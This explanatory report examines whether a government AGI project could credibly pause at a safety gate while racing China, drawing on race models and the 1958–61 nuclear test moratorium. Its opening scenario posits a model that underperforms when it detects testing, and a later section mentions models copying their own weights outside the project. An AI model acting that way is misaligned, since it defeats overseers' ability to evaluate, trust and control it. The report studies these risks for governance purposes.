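# Whether a State AGI Project Could Credibly Halt at a Safety Gate During a Race with Rivals

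## Safety gates in a state AGI project, and what makes a halt credible

A safety gate is a set point in the development of an AI system at which work must stop unless the developers meet stated safety conditions. Gates feature in plans for a state AGI project, a program that a government owns or directs to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Obeying a gate would be difficult because a government would most likely start such a project to compete with another government, and it would have to stop work while its rival might continue.

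Suppose the United States runs the project and China, its nearest rival, is eight months behind. The project has trained a new model and wants to use it for the project's own research. Tests suggest that the model underperforms when it can tell it is being tested, and the safety staff cannot explain why. This triggers the safety gate, and the staff think the repair could take six weeks or two years. The president can stop and try to persuade China to stop too, stop alone and let the lead shrink, or overrule the gate and continue with a model that nobody fully understands. If the president does stop, China has no obvious reason to believe that the project has halted.

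The gate in this example guards mainly against loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, expects that losing control of systems more capable than people would be irreversible, so her design puts the stop before the risky step. The race depends largely on model weights and compute. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model, so one theft could erase an eight-month lead. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI, measured in arithmetic operations or in chips. It is one of the few parts of AI work for which regulators have set a numerical threshold. The Biden administration's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, required developers to notify the government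 of training runs above 10^26 operations.

### How close governments are to running such a project

No government is publicly known to run a state AGI project, but the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made funding one its first key recommendation. The report, which all 12 commissioners voted for, called on Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to AGI. Its definition of AGI starts with systems as good as people in every cognitive domain and ends with systems that surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The commission proposed multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and a "DX" rating, the top priority grade in the Pentagon's procurement system, for the goods those companies need. These measures would speed up the work but would not make anyone responsible for halting it.

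The commission described a program that the government directs through contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the government could go further without formally nationalizing any company. Under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president steer the supply of materials and compel companies to take defense contracts, the government might take control of so much compute that nobody outside the project could train a leading model. She adds that the legal case for this is contested.

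The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), an opinion piece, describes a workshop at which six professional forecasters and five policy experts considered what role the government might play in advanced AI. The participants doubted that the government could manage development directly, because the talent is concentrated in a handful of private labs. The piece concludes that a second Manhattan Project is "not feasible", but the judgment of eleven people is weak support for that conclusion, and the workshop took place before the government began to intervene in the labs' decisions.

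Those interventions came in June 2026. The order President Trump signed on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on their skill at cyber operations. The order explicitly states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

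Ten days later, a government order took two models off the market anyway. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a letter on June 12 barred every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company saw no way to comply except to switch both models off for all customers. The letter cited national security without giving details, but Anthropic understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Fable 5 was back by July 1, after Commerce relaxed the controls (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). In the meantime, OpenAI confirmed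 that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the government had vetted.

The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but had still not published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

The American state can therefore stop a company from offering a model within hours, using export law that Congress did not write for the purpose. This power falls well short of a safety gate in a state project. The government restricted access to finished models, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it ordered the company to stop training new ones. Its concern was misuse by hackers, which fits the shift of federal attention from AI safety to AI security that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial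 Intelligence* (2026) describes. A government also gives up far less by halting a private firm's product than by halting the program on which it has staked its own position against China.

Anthropic says that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process with clear rules and technical grounds, and that the June directive met none of those standards. The company had an obvious interest in saying so. Still, when a government orders a stop without published criteria and lifts it after private talks, foreign observers learn very little about when it would order another.

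The newest federal body changes little. On October 4 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members as the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. The group reports to the president and the White House chief of staff, and its task is to coordinate the federal effort so that America keeps its lead. The president has not said what powers it will have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). For now it looks like a coordinating committee, and it has no laboratory of its own.

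### Hastings-Woodhouse's design

Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that the US government has already centralized AGI development under its control, and takes no position on whether it should. In her proposal, the project would define "tripwire capabilities", abilities so dangerous that work must stop when a model shows them. It would also have fixed checkpoints before and after the main training run, before the project uses the model internally, and before the model gets access to further systems, data or compute. At each checkpoint, the technical teams must present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for the next step. A civilian board of technical experts must approve the safety case by a supermajority.

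The credibility of a halt depends mostly on the voting rule. Two of the US nuclear safety bodies that she takes as models have five seats. If an AGI board had five members and needed four votes to proceed, two doubters could stop the project from going forward. Nobody would need the courage to call a halt, because the project would halt by default unless four members were persuaded to continue.

In her scheme, the president alone could also stop training at any moment. The order would have to pass through a designated person on site, since the data centers would have no outside connection. But the board, which would draw its authority from an act of Congress, would have the final say over resuming after an emergency stop.

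Hastings-Woodhouse argues that "pauses are likely to be necessary", because the project should keep strictly to the safety-case standard and may be able to train very advanced models before convincing safety cases for them are possible. Nobody can say beforehand how long a pause will last, since it ends when researchers solve a problem they do not yet know how to solve.

She argues that centralization would help safety gates hold up in a race, because a single project can set one standard without worrying that a less careful domestic competitor will profit from it. She cites a clause in Anthropic's safety policy that let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. But she acknowledges that competition with China would also tempt a government project to lower its safeguards, and that when tests are inconclusive, fear of being overtaken may lead the project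 to accept some risk of catastrophe.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes separating these roles. The board would judge only technical safety and leave strategy to others. One team would estimate risks and another would manage them. The office tracking Chinese progress would be separate from the people building AGI, so that nobody could exaggerate the threat to justify going faster. Her precedent is the original Manhattan Project, some of whose scientists later concluded that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven its haste. These arrangements would probably make the assessment of danger more honest, but they do less to ensure that the project halts in response. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that concern about competitiveness could come to influence the board's tolerance for risk, and Congress can repeal any act it passes.

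She also proposes a "US pause" for cases where the project has stopped over an imminent catastrophic risk, the board finds the concern credible, and there seems to be no safe way forward for some time. Under it, the United States would tell China that it has paused, ideally provide verifiable evidence of the capabilities that caused the alarm, and start working toward a non-proliferation treaty. Proof that a certain kind of model behaves dangerously would give China its own reason to stop, rather than only America's word. The plan doesn't address what happens if China receives this message and keeps training.

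### What stops, and for how long

From here on, a halt means a stop to training more capable models or to using them inside the project. Safety research may continue. The definition includes internal use because a model can do harm and speed up the race without reaching the public. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the examples of a model that copies its own weights to outside machines and one that accelerates AI research until people can no longer follow it. A government that withdrew a product while its researchers kept using the same model to build the next one would not meet this definition.

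The exception for safety research is hard to avoid, because the problem behind the halt would never get solved without it. But it makes the halt harder to verify. Safety researchers run models, and sometimes train them, on the same chips as everybody else, and Hastings-Woodhouse observes that inspectors in a data center would find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted from prohibited computation. A rival could confirm a complete shutdown more easily, but a shutdown would be much less useful because it would stop the safety research too.

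Halts also differ in what brings them to an end:

- In a **unilateral halt** one side stops alone, whatever the other does. The pauses that AI companies made in 2026 were of this kind.
- A **reciprocal halt** lasts only while the rival also stops, as in the nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61.
- A **bounded halt** has a fixed end date or review date. Either of the other kinds can be bounded as well.

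The "US pause" begins as a unilateral halt with no end date, and the treaty is supposed to turn it into a reciprocal one. The leading side gives up more in that first stage than in any other kind of halt. In the example of the eight-month lead, the president would be agreeing to lose an unknown share of it, possibly all of it, before knowing whether China would join. A bounded halt limits the loss, but its end date may come before the safety case is ready, and then the project must either extend the halt or go ahead with the problem unsolved. A reciprocal halt removes most of the fear of falling behind, but it requires each side to know what the other is doing.

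### What makes a halt credible

A halt is credible when the state has reason to carry it out once the gate is triggered and others have reason to believe that it will. A government may stop in good faith while its rival takes the announcement for a trick, or it may win the rival's trust and then cheat. A halt can also collapse at home after the project and the rival have both accepted it. Any proposed gate should therefore be judged on whether the project would stop, whether the rival would believe it, and whether the halt would hold at home.

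**Will the project itself stop?** It is easy to promise to obey a gate while the gate is years off and the lead looks comfortable. The project has to keep that promise when the model is finished, the rival is close and the evidence of danger is ambiguous, and the officials in charge by then may not be the ones who made it. A rule like Hastings-Woodhouse's supermajority makes it harder to carry on, but a president who badly wanted to carry on could try to replace the board, go to Congress or ignore the vote. Much therefore depends on what the president stands to lose by stopping, and on how much of the lead is usable, meaning that the project can give it up during a halt and still be in first place.

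The secrecy that protects a project's model weights from theft also hides whether the project has stopped. From Beijing, a data center with no outside connection looks much the same whether it is training a new model or running safety tests on an old one. A rival that does not believe in the halt will keep going, which puts the side that stopped further behind and makes its halt less likely to last. The rival might also turn to sabotage, the central threat in a proposed deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

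The country might not tolerate a halt. In June 2026, the government had held back a few commercial models for only a matter of weeks, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) was already warning that such moves could slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. A president who halted the national project would face the same charge on a far larger scale, from a public and a Congress that had paid for a race. Opponents would only need to show that China was catching up, not that the halt was a mistake.

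What helps with one of these questions can hurt with another. If a president announces the halt on television, China has more reason to believe it, because reversing it would be embarrassing, but domestic opponents also learn what to attack. Keeping the halt secret avoids the fight at home but gives China no reason to slow down.

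## Why a state in a race has reasons to keep going

A government that halts at a safety gate gives up part of its lead to reduce a danger that its own experts may dispute. Economists and political scientists have modeled this choice as a trade-off between speed and safety. Their models leave out almost everything about real governments, so they cannot predict what a particular president would do. They are more useful for working out which beliefs would make stopping the better choice.

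### Models of a race for a dangerous technology

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned level of capability and then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it does not, everyone suffers a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At full enmity (e = 1), a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

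In the model's equilibrium, no team can gain by changing only its own choice. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, the level of enmity between the teams. A team with a lead of 0.2 takes a fifth of the possible precautions at full enmity (e = 1), and two-fifths when enmity is half as strong. If it took more, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake it.

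More competitors usually make the race more dangerous and, surprisingly, so does more information about teams' capabilities. For two teams at full enmity, with capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, the paper's formulas give a 50% risk of disaster if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 67% if every team knows them all. With five teams, the risks are 80% and 83%. The higher risk with more teams supports Hastings-Woodhouse's point that gates are easier to keep when there is only one domestic project.

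These bleak numbers come from the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety decides the race when two teams are nearly level.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption. In their model of two competing states, the one that performs better is more likely, but not certain, to win. How much more likely depends on what they call decisiveness. When decisiveness is low, luck plays a large part, so a state gains little by cutting safety and both take care. As decisiveness rises, the risk of disaster generally rises too. When states can see each other's capabilities, those that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close drastically reduce safety. Overall, such openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness is high.

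The development of the atomic bomb is an example of how a race can become more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the US government to forecast how long the work would take. It greatly increased spending on the bomb, and the share that went to safety began to fall. If AGI development follows the same course, a safety gate near the end would trigger a halt just when a delay would hurt the state most. The model cannot show whether AGI development will follow that course, because it treats decisiveness as fixed and assumes that both states know it.

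In both models each side chooses its level of safety once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race over many rounds, which is closer to the decision to halt. In every round a state can wait, use a modest version of the technology that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster. Both states may learn more as time passes, and a state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can use the technology without risk, but its rival may get there first while it waits.

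When enmity between the two states is low enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither uses the technology until it has mastered it, and the risk of disaster is zero. The risk rises when the state that is behind is very hostile and has a decent chance of winning if it cuts corners. It then gambles on a version it does not fully understand, and the leader may take more risk itself to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. This result assumes that a laggard that moves early has some chance of winning, however far ahead the leader is. If a crude early system stood no chance against a better one, the laggard would have less reason to gamble.

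*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and that they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Participants had far less at stake than a government does, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

A president considering a halt would have to take into account that it lets the laggard come closer. A rival that had been content to wait while it was far behind might then become willing to take risks.

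A halt that only partly solves the safety problem could also increase the total risk of disaster, because states that had been too worried to use the technology may then go ahead. In one set of calculations by Stafford and colleagues, with fairly low enmity between two states, both always used their most powerful versions when each use carried less than about a 17% risk of disaster, and held back when the risk was above about 20%.

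### A worked example

A single formula captures much of this reasoning. State A is ahead in the race and finishes first with probability w. It values a safe win at 1, a safe win by its rival at v and a catastrophe at 0. The risk of catastrophe is a if State A finishes first and b if the rival does. State A's expected payoff is then:

w(1 − a) + (1 − w)v(1 − b)

Emery-Xu and colleagues use a payoff of the same form, in which v equals 1 minus enmity.

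Suppose State A has an 80% chance of finishing first and a 20% risk of catastrophe if it does. State A estimates the risk of catastrophe at 30% if the rival finishes first, and it values a safe win by the rival at 0.3. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them.

| State A's choice | w | a | b | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.682 |
| Halt alone, indefinitely | 0 | – | 0.3 | 0.21 |
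| Bounded halt that costs little of the lead | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.728 |
| Bounded halt that costs most of the lead | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.506 |
| Reciprocal halt | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.817 |

If State A continues, its expected payoff is 0.682, with 0.64 from its own possible win (0.8 × 0.8) and 0.042 from the rival's (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.7). If it halts alone and never resumes, the rival is certain to finish first and is no more careful than before, so State A's expected payoff is only 0.21 (0.3 × 0.7).

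A bounded halt is better than continuing as long as it does not use up too much of the lead. The break-even point is a w of about 0.64, so State A can give up about a fifth of its chance of finishing first in return for cutting its risk from 20% to 5%. How many months it can halt depends on how quickly the rival is catching up.

The reciprocal halt has the highest payoff because State A keeps its 80% chance of finishing first and both sides use the time to reduce their risk. Unlike a permanent ban, it allows the race to resume afterward with State A still ahead.

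### How beliefs about losing and about the danger change the answer

The value of v depends on what a government expects to happen if its rival wins. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, quotes a 2024 argument by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that falling months behind on AGI could mean being left behind permanently. For a president who took that view, v would be close to zero, and a bounded halt would be worthwhile only if it left State A with at least a 67% chance of finishing first. If v were 0.9, a chance of about 43% would be enough.

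There are reasons to think v is well above zero. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AGI would not enable a state to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or to defend itself perfectly against them. Even a state with a huge economic and military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, regardless of what it can actually do. A US president who wrongly expected China's AGI to cancel out America's nuclear deterrent would have as strong a motive to race as one who was right.

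Disagreement about *a* matters at least as much. Suppose one adviser thinks the model at the gate carries a 5% risk and that a halt would not reduce it. For this adviser, continuing is worth 0.802, and even a halt that gives up little of the lead lowers the payoff to 0.728. Another adviser puts the risk at 50% and expects a halt to cut it to 5%. For this adviser, continuing is worth only 0.442, and even a halt that gives up most of the lead is better, at 0.506. The two advisers can agree completely about China and about what losing would mean and still give opposite advice.

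Even a very alarmed state would rarely be justified in halting alone indefinitely. Such a halt is better for State A than continuing only if v(1 − b) is greater than 1 − a, whatever its chance of finishing first. If v and b are both 0.3, State A would have to estimate its own risk of catastrophe, a, at more than 79%.

A worse potential catastrophe does not necessarily give a state more reason to stop. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the shared catastrophe is, and the prospect of coming second makes waiting less valuable. The worked example gives a similar result when State A compares continuing with stopping for good. State A suffers the catastrophe whoever causes it, so if it thinks its rival is more careless, a worse catastrophe is another reason to finish first. Each government may find it easy to believe that the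 other is more careless.

### Why a promise may not hold when the gate fires

When a government designs a safety gate, its promise to obey the gate immediately reassures the public, the project's own scientists, and perhaps the rival. By the time the gate is triggered, the government has already had most of the benefit of that promise and now faces the disadvantages of stopping. Economists call this a time-consistency problem. The plan that was best at the start is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, even though the planner's goals haven't changed.

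Suppose the designers expect a short halt that leaves State A with a 70% chance of finishing first (w = 0.7). Obeying the gate is worth 0.728 to them and continuing is worth 0.682, so their promise to halt is sincere. Years later the rival is closer. State A now has a 60% chance of finishing first if it continues and a 40% chance if it halts, which makes continuing worth 0.564 and halting 0.506. The president therefore breaks the promise, despite having the same values and the same estimate of the danger as the people who made it.

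A triggered gate is also evidence of danger, which should make stopping more attractive. If the test results convince the president that the risk is 50%, continuing is worth only 0.384 and halting is clearly better. The promise to halt is therefore most likely to be broken when the evidence is ambiguous.

Uncertainty about how long the repair will take makes the decision to halt harder. Suppose State A again starts with an 80% chance of finishing first, which a quick repair would reduce to 70% and a slow one to 40%. If the president must wait until the repair is finished, halting is the better choice only if a quick repair is at least 79% likely. A review date lowers that threshold. If State A can resume at the review date with the danger unrepaired and still have a 70% chance of finishing first, that outcome is worth 0.623, and a 56% chance of a quick repair is enough to justify the halt.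 But the rival will notice that a review date also makes the halt easier to abandon.

Governments can try to solve the problem through precommitment, or restricting their own future choices. Rules like Hastings-Woodhouse's supermajority vote can withstand haste or ordinary optimism, when the government has little to gain by breaking them.

A promise can also be conditional on what the rival does. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if both sides would rather hold back together than race, and one credibly commits to holding back as long as the other does, the other has reason to make the same commitment. But they doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when a state believes its survival is at stake. They consider a public statement a fairly weak commitment because a government that breaks its word loses mainly credibility. A government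 may accept losing credibility if it expects to lose the race by stopping.

A completely binding promise to stop might even do harm. If the rival knew that State A would stop alone and not restart, it could count on winning by carrying on, and State A would be left with its payoff of 0.21. A government therefore has good reason to keep a way out of any commitment that is neither limited nor conditional on what the rival does, though each way out makes the promise harder to believe.

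### The argument that racing is self-defeating

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, is neither inevitable nor in a state's interest. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions behind the case for racing: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand what is at stake. They argue that if these assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

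A rival that expected the United States to gain such an advantage would see the American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centers before the project could finish. Losing control of a system that could overpower the world's militaries would be catastrophic for the state that built it. The paper takes no position on how likely losing control is in absolute terms, but argues that a decisive advantage would require very rapid progress, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have enough power to end democracy at home.

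Supporters of racing usually assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of racing make it a trust dilemma instead, in which a state prefers to hold back if its rival does and races only because it fears that the rival will. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

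With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. For this reason, the paper argues that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But if holding back together were worth 3 instead of 10, the state would need at least an even chance. The trust required depends heavily on how much better mutual restraint is than a race.

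The worked example is close to the border between the two games. If both sides have agreed to a reciprocal halt and State A cheats, it is certain to finish first, but its risk stays at 20%. Its payoff is then 0.80, slightly less than the 0.817 it would get by keeping the agreement. If State A thought its risk was 15%, cheating would be worth 0.85, and it would have a reason to cheat.

The rival has a stronger motive to cheat, even if it has the same values as State A. Keeping the agreement is worth only 0.418 to it, because it will probably lose anyway. If it cheats, its risk stays at 30%, but it gains overall if cheating raises its chance of finishing first from 20% to more than about 32%. The leader can therefore be in a trust dilemma while the rival has good reason to cheat if it expects to escape detection. Katzke and Futerman's table cannot show this difference because it gives both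 sides identical payoffs.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a more general threshold. If losing control of AI is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a trust problem once the risk of losing control passes 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%, and if the two are equal in size, it is 50%. How bad it would be to lose to the rival does not affect these thresholds, but a government that values winning more will have a higher one. One reader objected that decision-makers who hoped AI would save them from aging and death might value winning very highly.

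*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives another argument for restraint, that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a government that assumes its rival's pace won't change in response overestimates what it gains by speeding up. The worked example has the same weakness because it treats the rival's progress and carelessness as fixed unless both sides halt.

The most serious reply to Katzke and Futerman is that leaders may not share their view of the risks. Their argument requires governments to understand what superintelligence could do for whoever builds it first. A government can understand those benefits and still dismiss the danger of losing control. Even a government that accepts the danger may decide to build. In their own example, the United States is on the verge of superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It goes ahead because it sees a 20% chance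 that China will build superintelligence if America does not, an outcome it considers just as bad.

In the model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), the outcome also depends on perceptions. Two countries are more likely to accelerate when the perceived advantage of being first is larger than the perceived risks. When the risks seem larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Both countries in the model have the same information and the same view of the risks, the condition real governments are least likely to meet. If Washington put the risk at 20% and Beijing at 2%, Beijing could see an opportunity in a halt that Washington considered sensible.

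Abraham and colleagues expect incentives to favor acceleration until countries can coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each country knows the risks and knows that the other does too. Hastings-Woodhouse would have a paused project share evidence with China. This could supply some of that common knowledge, if the president accepted the loss of secrecy.

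## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

From November 1958 to the end of August 1961, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons without a treaty or inspectors. The moratorium is an early and well-documented case of a reciprocal halt between rivals who each suspected that the other would cheat.

Governments stopped testing because the public feared fallout, the radioactive dust from explosions in the open air, and because each side wanted to look more peaceful than the other. No safety gate triggered the halt. It applied only to test explosions, while the laboratories kept designing weapons and the arsenals stayed in place.

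### How the halt began

On March 31, 1958, the Soviet government announced that it would stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished an intense series of tests, and the United States was about to begin its own, Hardtack I, in the Pacific. A halt then would have left Soviet scientists with fresh data to analyze while the United States canceled its program. The United States went ahead with its tests. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023), a study for the research organization CNA, quotes President Eisenhower's irritated reply to the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev. Eisenhower wrote that Moscow had promised in bold headlines not to test again but had added "in small type" that it might do so if the Americans went ahead.

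Eisenhower still had to answer the offer. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned that much of the world saw the United States as a militaristic nation. In an April 1958 memo in the nuclear archive of ICAAD, a human rights organization, Dulles suggested suspending tests for about a year while the two sides installed a control system, and continuing the suspension only if the system was working by then. In a March 1958 paper in the State Department Office of the Historian's collection, the Defense Department opposed any halt outside a broader agreement with "very large compensating advantages". In another paper in the ICAAD archive, the department called it "untenable" to assume that testing mattered more to the Soviets than to the Americans.

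White House scientists disagreed. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported in March that by the end of 1958 the United States should be ahead in nearly all weight classes of weapons, so a ban would leave it with important technical advantages. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) summarizes this report and other declassified documents. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether monitors could detect secret tests. They agreed that 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or how to decide whether a suspicious tremor justified an on-site inspection.

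Eisenhower made his decision on August 18. At a White House meeting that McDonnell describes, Deputy Defense Secretary Donald Quarles argued that stopping tests would leave the United States worse off unless the political gains outweighed the military loss. The president's science adviser, James Killian, replied that a pause would help the United States because it was ahead. State A in the worked example did best under a reciprocal halt for the same reason.

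Two days later, Eisenhower told Lewis Strauss, until recently the head of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which developed the weapons, that the commission's case for testing "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future". On August 22 he announced that the United States would stop testing for a year from October 31 if the Soviets did too, while the three governments negotiated a permanent ban.

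In late August, Eisenhower's advisers discussed suspending tests for only nine months. *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, the note taken by his staff secretary, Goodpaster, records the drawback: the United States would seem to be stopping only until it was ready for another test series in the middle of 1959. Rivals can see that a state gives up almost nothing by halting only between two rounds of experiments.

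Both sides then hurried to test before the halt began. As early as July, Eisenhower had told Dulles that the AEC should "tack on" to Hardtack I any tests it really needed, because a political decision to stop was probably coming soon (Greene (1958), in *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles*). The United States added a second series, Hardtack II, which ended just before the deadline. The Soviet Union held 17 tests in September and October, then two more on November 1 and 3, after the halt had formally begun. Eisenhower, who remarked that there had recently been "more testing than thinking", let them pass, partly because he hoped that the Soviets would now stop. Treating those two tests as a breach would have ended the halt in its first week.

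A government that announced a halt to AI training two months in advance would give its own project and its rival the same reason to rush.

### How the halt weakened

The first setback came from Hardtack II, some of whose underground explosions were meant to show how well seismographs could tell a bomb from an earthquake. The results looked discouraging. On January 5, 1959, Killian told Eisenhower that the smallest underground test the Geneva system could reliably detect was about 20 kilotons, not five. When a bomb of a given size produces a weaker signal, more natural tremors resemble it, so inspectors would have to visit more places. Eisenhower concluded that a lasting ban would need far more stations or would have to exempt weapons of up to 20 kilotons.

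Burr and Montford explain that the new analysis was wrong in an important respect, because the Air Force office that tracked foreign nuclear programs had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists disputed the numbers, and even some Air Force scientists had doubts, but the work was so highly classified that nobody found the error for several years. In the meantime, the American negotiators had to tell the Soviets that the agreed technical basis for the talks no longer held. Dulles expected Moscow to regard this as "a breach of faith", and the Soviet delegation called the new data a diversion.

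Critics of the halt also worked out how a country could hide a test. Albert Latter, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that an explosion in a large enough underground cavity would send out a much weaker shock. A 10-kiloton test would need a cavity of about a million cubic meters, at an estimated cost of $2 million to $4 million. In theory, a 100-kiloton explosion could be made to look like a half-kiloton one. John McCloy, a veteran official who advised the State Department, thought the digging almost impossible, but reviewers found no flaw in the theory. In July 1959 a new science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told Eisenhower that catching small tests reliably would mean inspecting every Soviet tremor equivalent to half a kiloton or more, about 1,715 a year according to the same faulty earthquake data.

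The two sides meanwhile argued over how many inspections to allow. The Soviets at first wanted what amounted to a veto over each one. Khrushchev then suggested a fixed annual quota, and in July 1960 his negotiators offered three visits a year. The Americans and British wanted 20, and by the spring of 1961 would consider as few as 12. Moscow had some reason to fear espionage, since Eisenhower saw inspection partly as a way to get qualified observers into a closed country. In his memoirs, Khrushchev gave another reason for resisting inspection, which was that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A state that is behind may therefore refuse inspection even if it is keeping its word.

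By February 1959 the State Department's Douglas Dillon was telling colleagues that the Soviets would probably never sign an acceptable treaty. He said the priority was to keep them from blaming the United States for the failure. The testing halt lasted another two and a half years.

The moratorium's formal basis ended much sooner. In August 1959 Washington extended its one-year halt to the end of December, and Moscow pledged not to test as long as the Western powers refrained. At the end of the year Eisenhower let the American commitment expire and declared the United States free to resume testing, but he continued to hold off voluntarily. The Pentagon had pressed for tests, but Vice President Nixon pointed out to the officials preparing the decision that Eisenhower had just returned from a goodwill tour and was about to meet Khrushchev at a summit. The State Department Office of the Historian's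 *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records that Kistiakowsky had already told the president that there was no immediate technical need for tests and that the question had become one of political judgment.

From January 1960, each side refrained from testing because the other did. Kimball and Boese note in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* that France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb that February. In May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit at which the leaders might have settled the inspection quota collapsed. Yet neither superpower resumed testing in response.

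### Experiments the halt allowed

The United States continued some very small nuclear experiments. In October 1959 Eisenhower approved a series to begin in January, each with a nuclear yield of less than one pound of TNT. McDonnell thinks they violated at least the spirit of the moratorium, and finds it unclear whether they were meant to make weapons safer and more reliable or to study how a country might conceal underground tests.

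*Hydronuclear Experiments* (1987), by Robert Thorn and Donald Westervelt of Los Alamos, one of the two main American weapons laboratories, describes the purpose of the experiments as safety. The scientists wanted to know whether a weapon would produce a nuclear explosion if its conventional explosive went off at a single point, as it might in a plane crash or a fire. They found that some designs had this problem, and they could not make all the necessary changes until full testing resumed. The account comes from the laboratory that ran the experiments, but the safety problem was real, and the scientists could not have answered their question without experimenting on weapons.

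An AI halt that exempts safety research will face the same difficulty, since a rival who learns of the work later has only the other side's word about its purpose. A government can also raise the limit on exempt work. On August 7, 1961, more than three weeks before the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, President Kennedy approved raising the ceiling on laboratory experiments to one ton, according to a list of documents in the State Department Office of the Historian's *August 1961*. The new ceiling was about 2,000 times the earlier one, though still tiny compared with a weapons test.

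### How it ended in 1961

Kennedy had promised Eisenhower in March 1960 that, if elected, he would honor any moratorium that ran past the end of Eisenhower's term. When talks reopened in Geneva a year later, the American delegation reported that the Soviets were not moving "in even the most minute particular". McCloy, now Kennedy's disarmament adviser, concluded that the Soviets wanted to avoid a prompt agreement (State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*).

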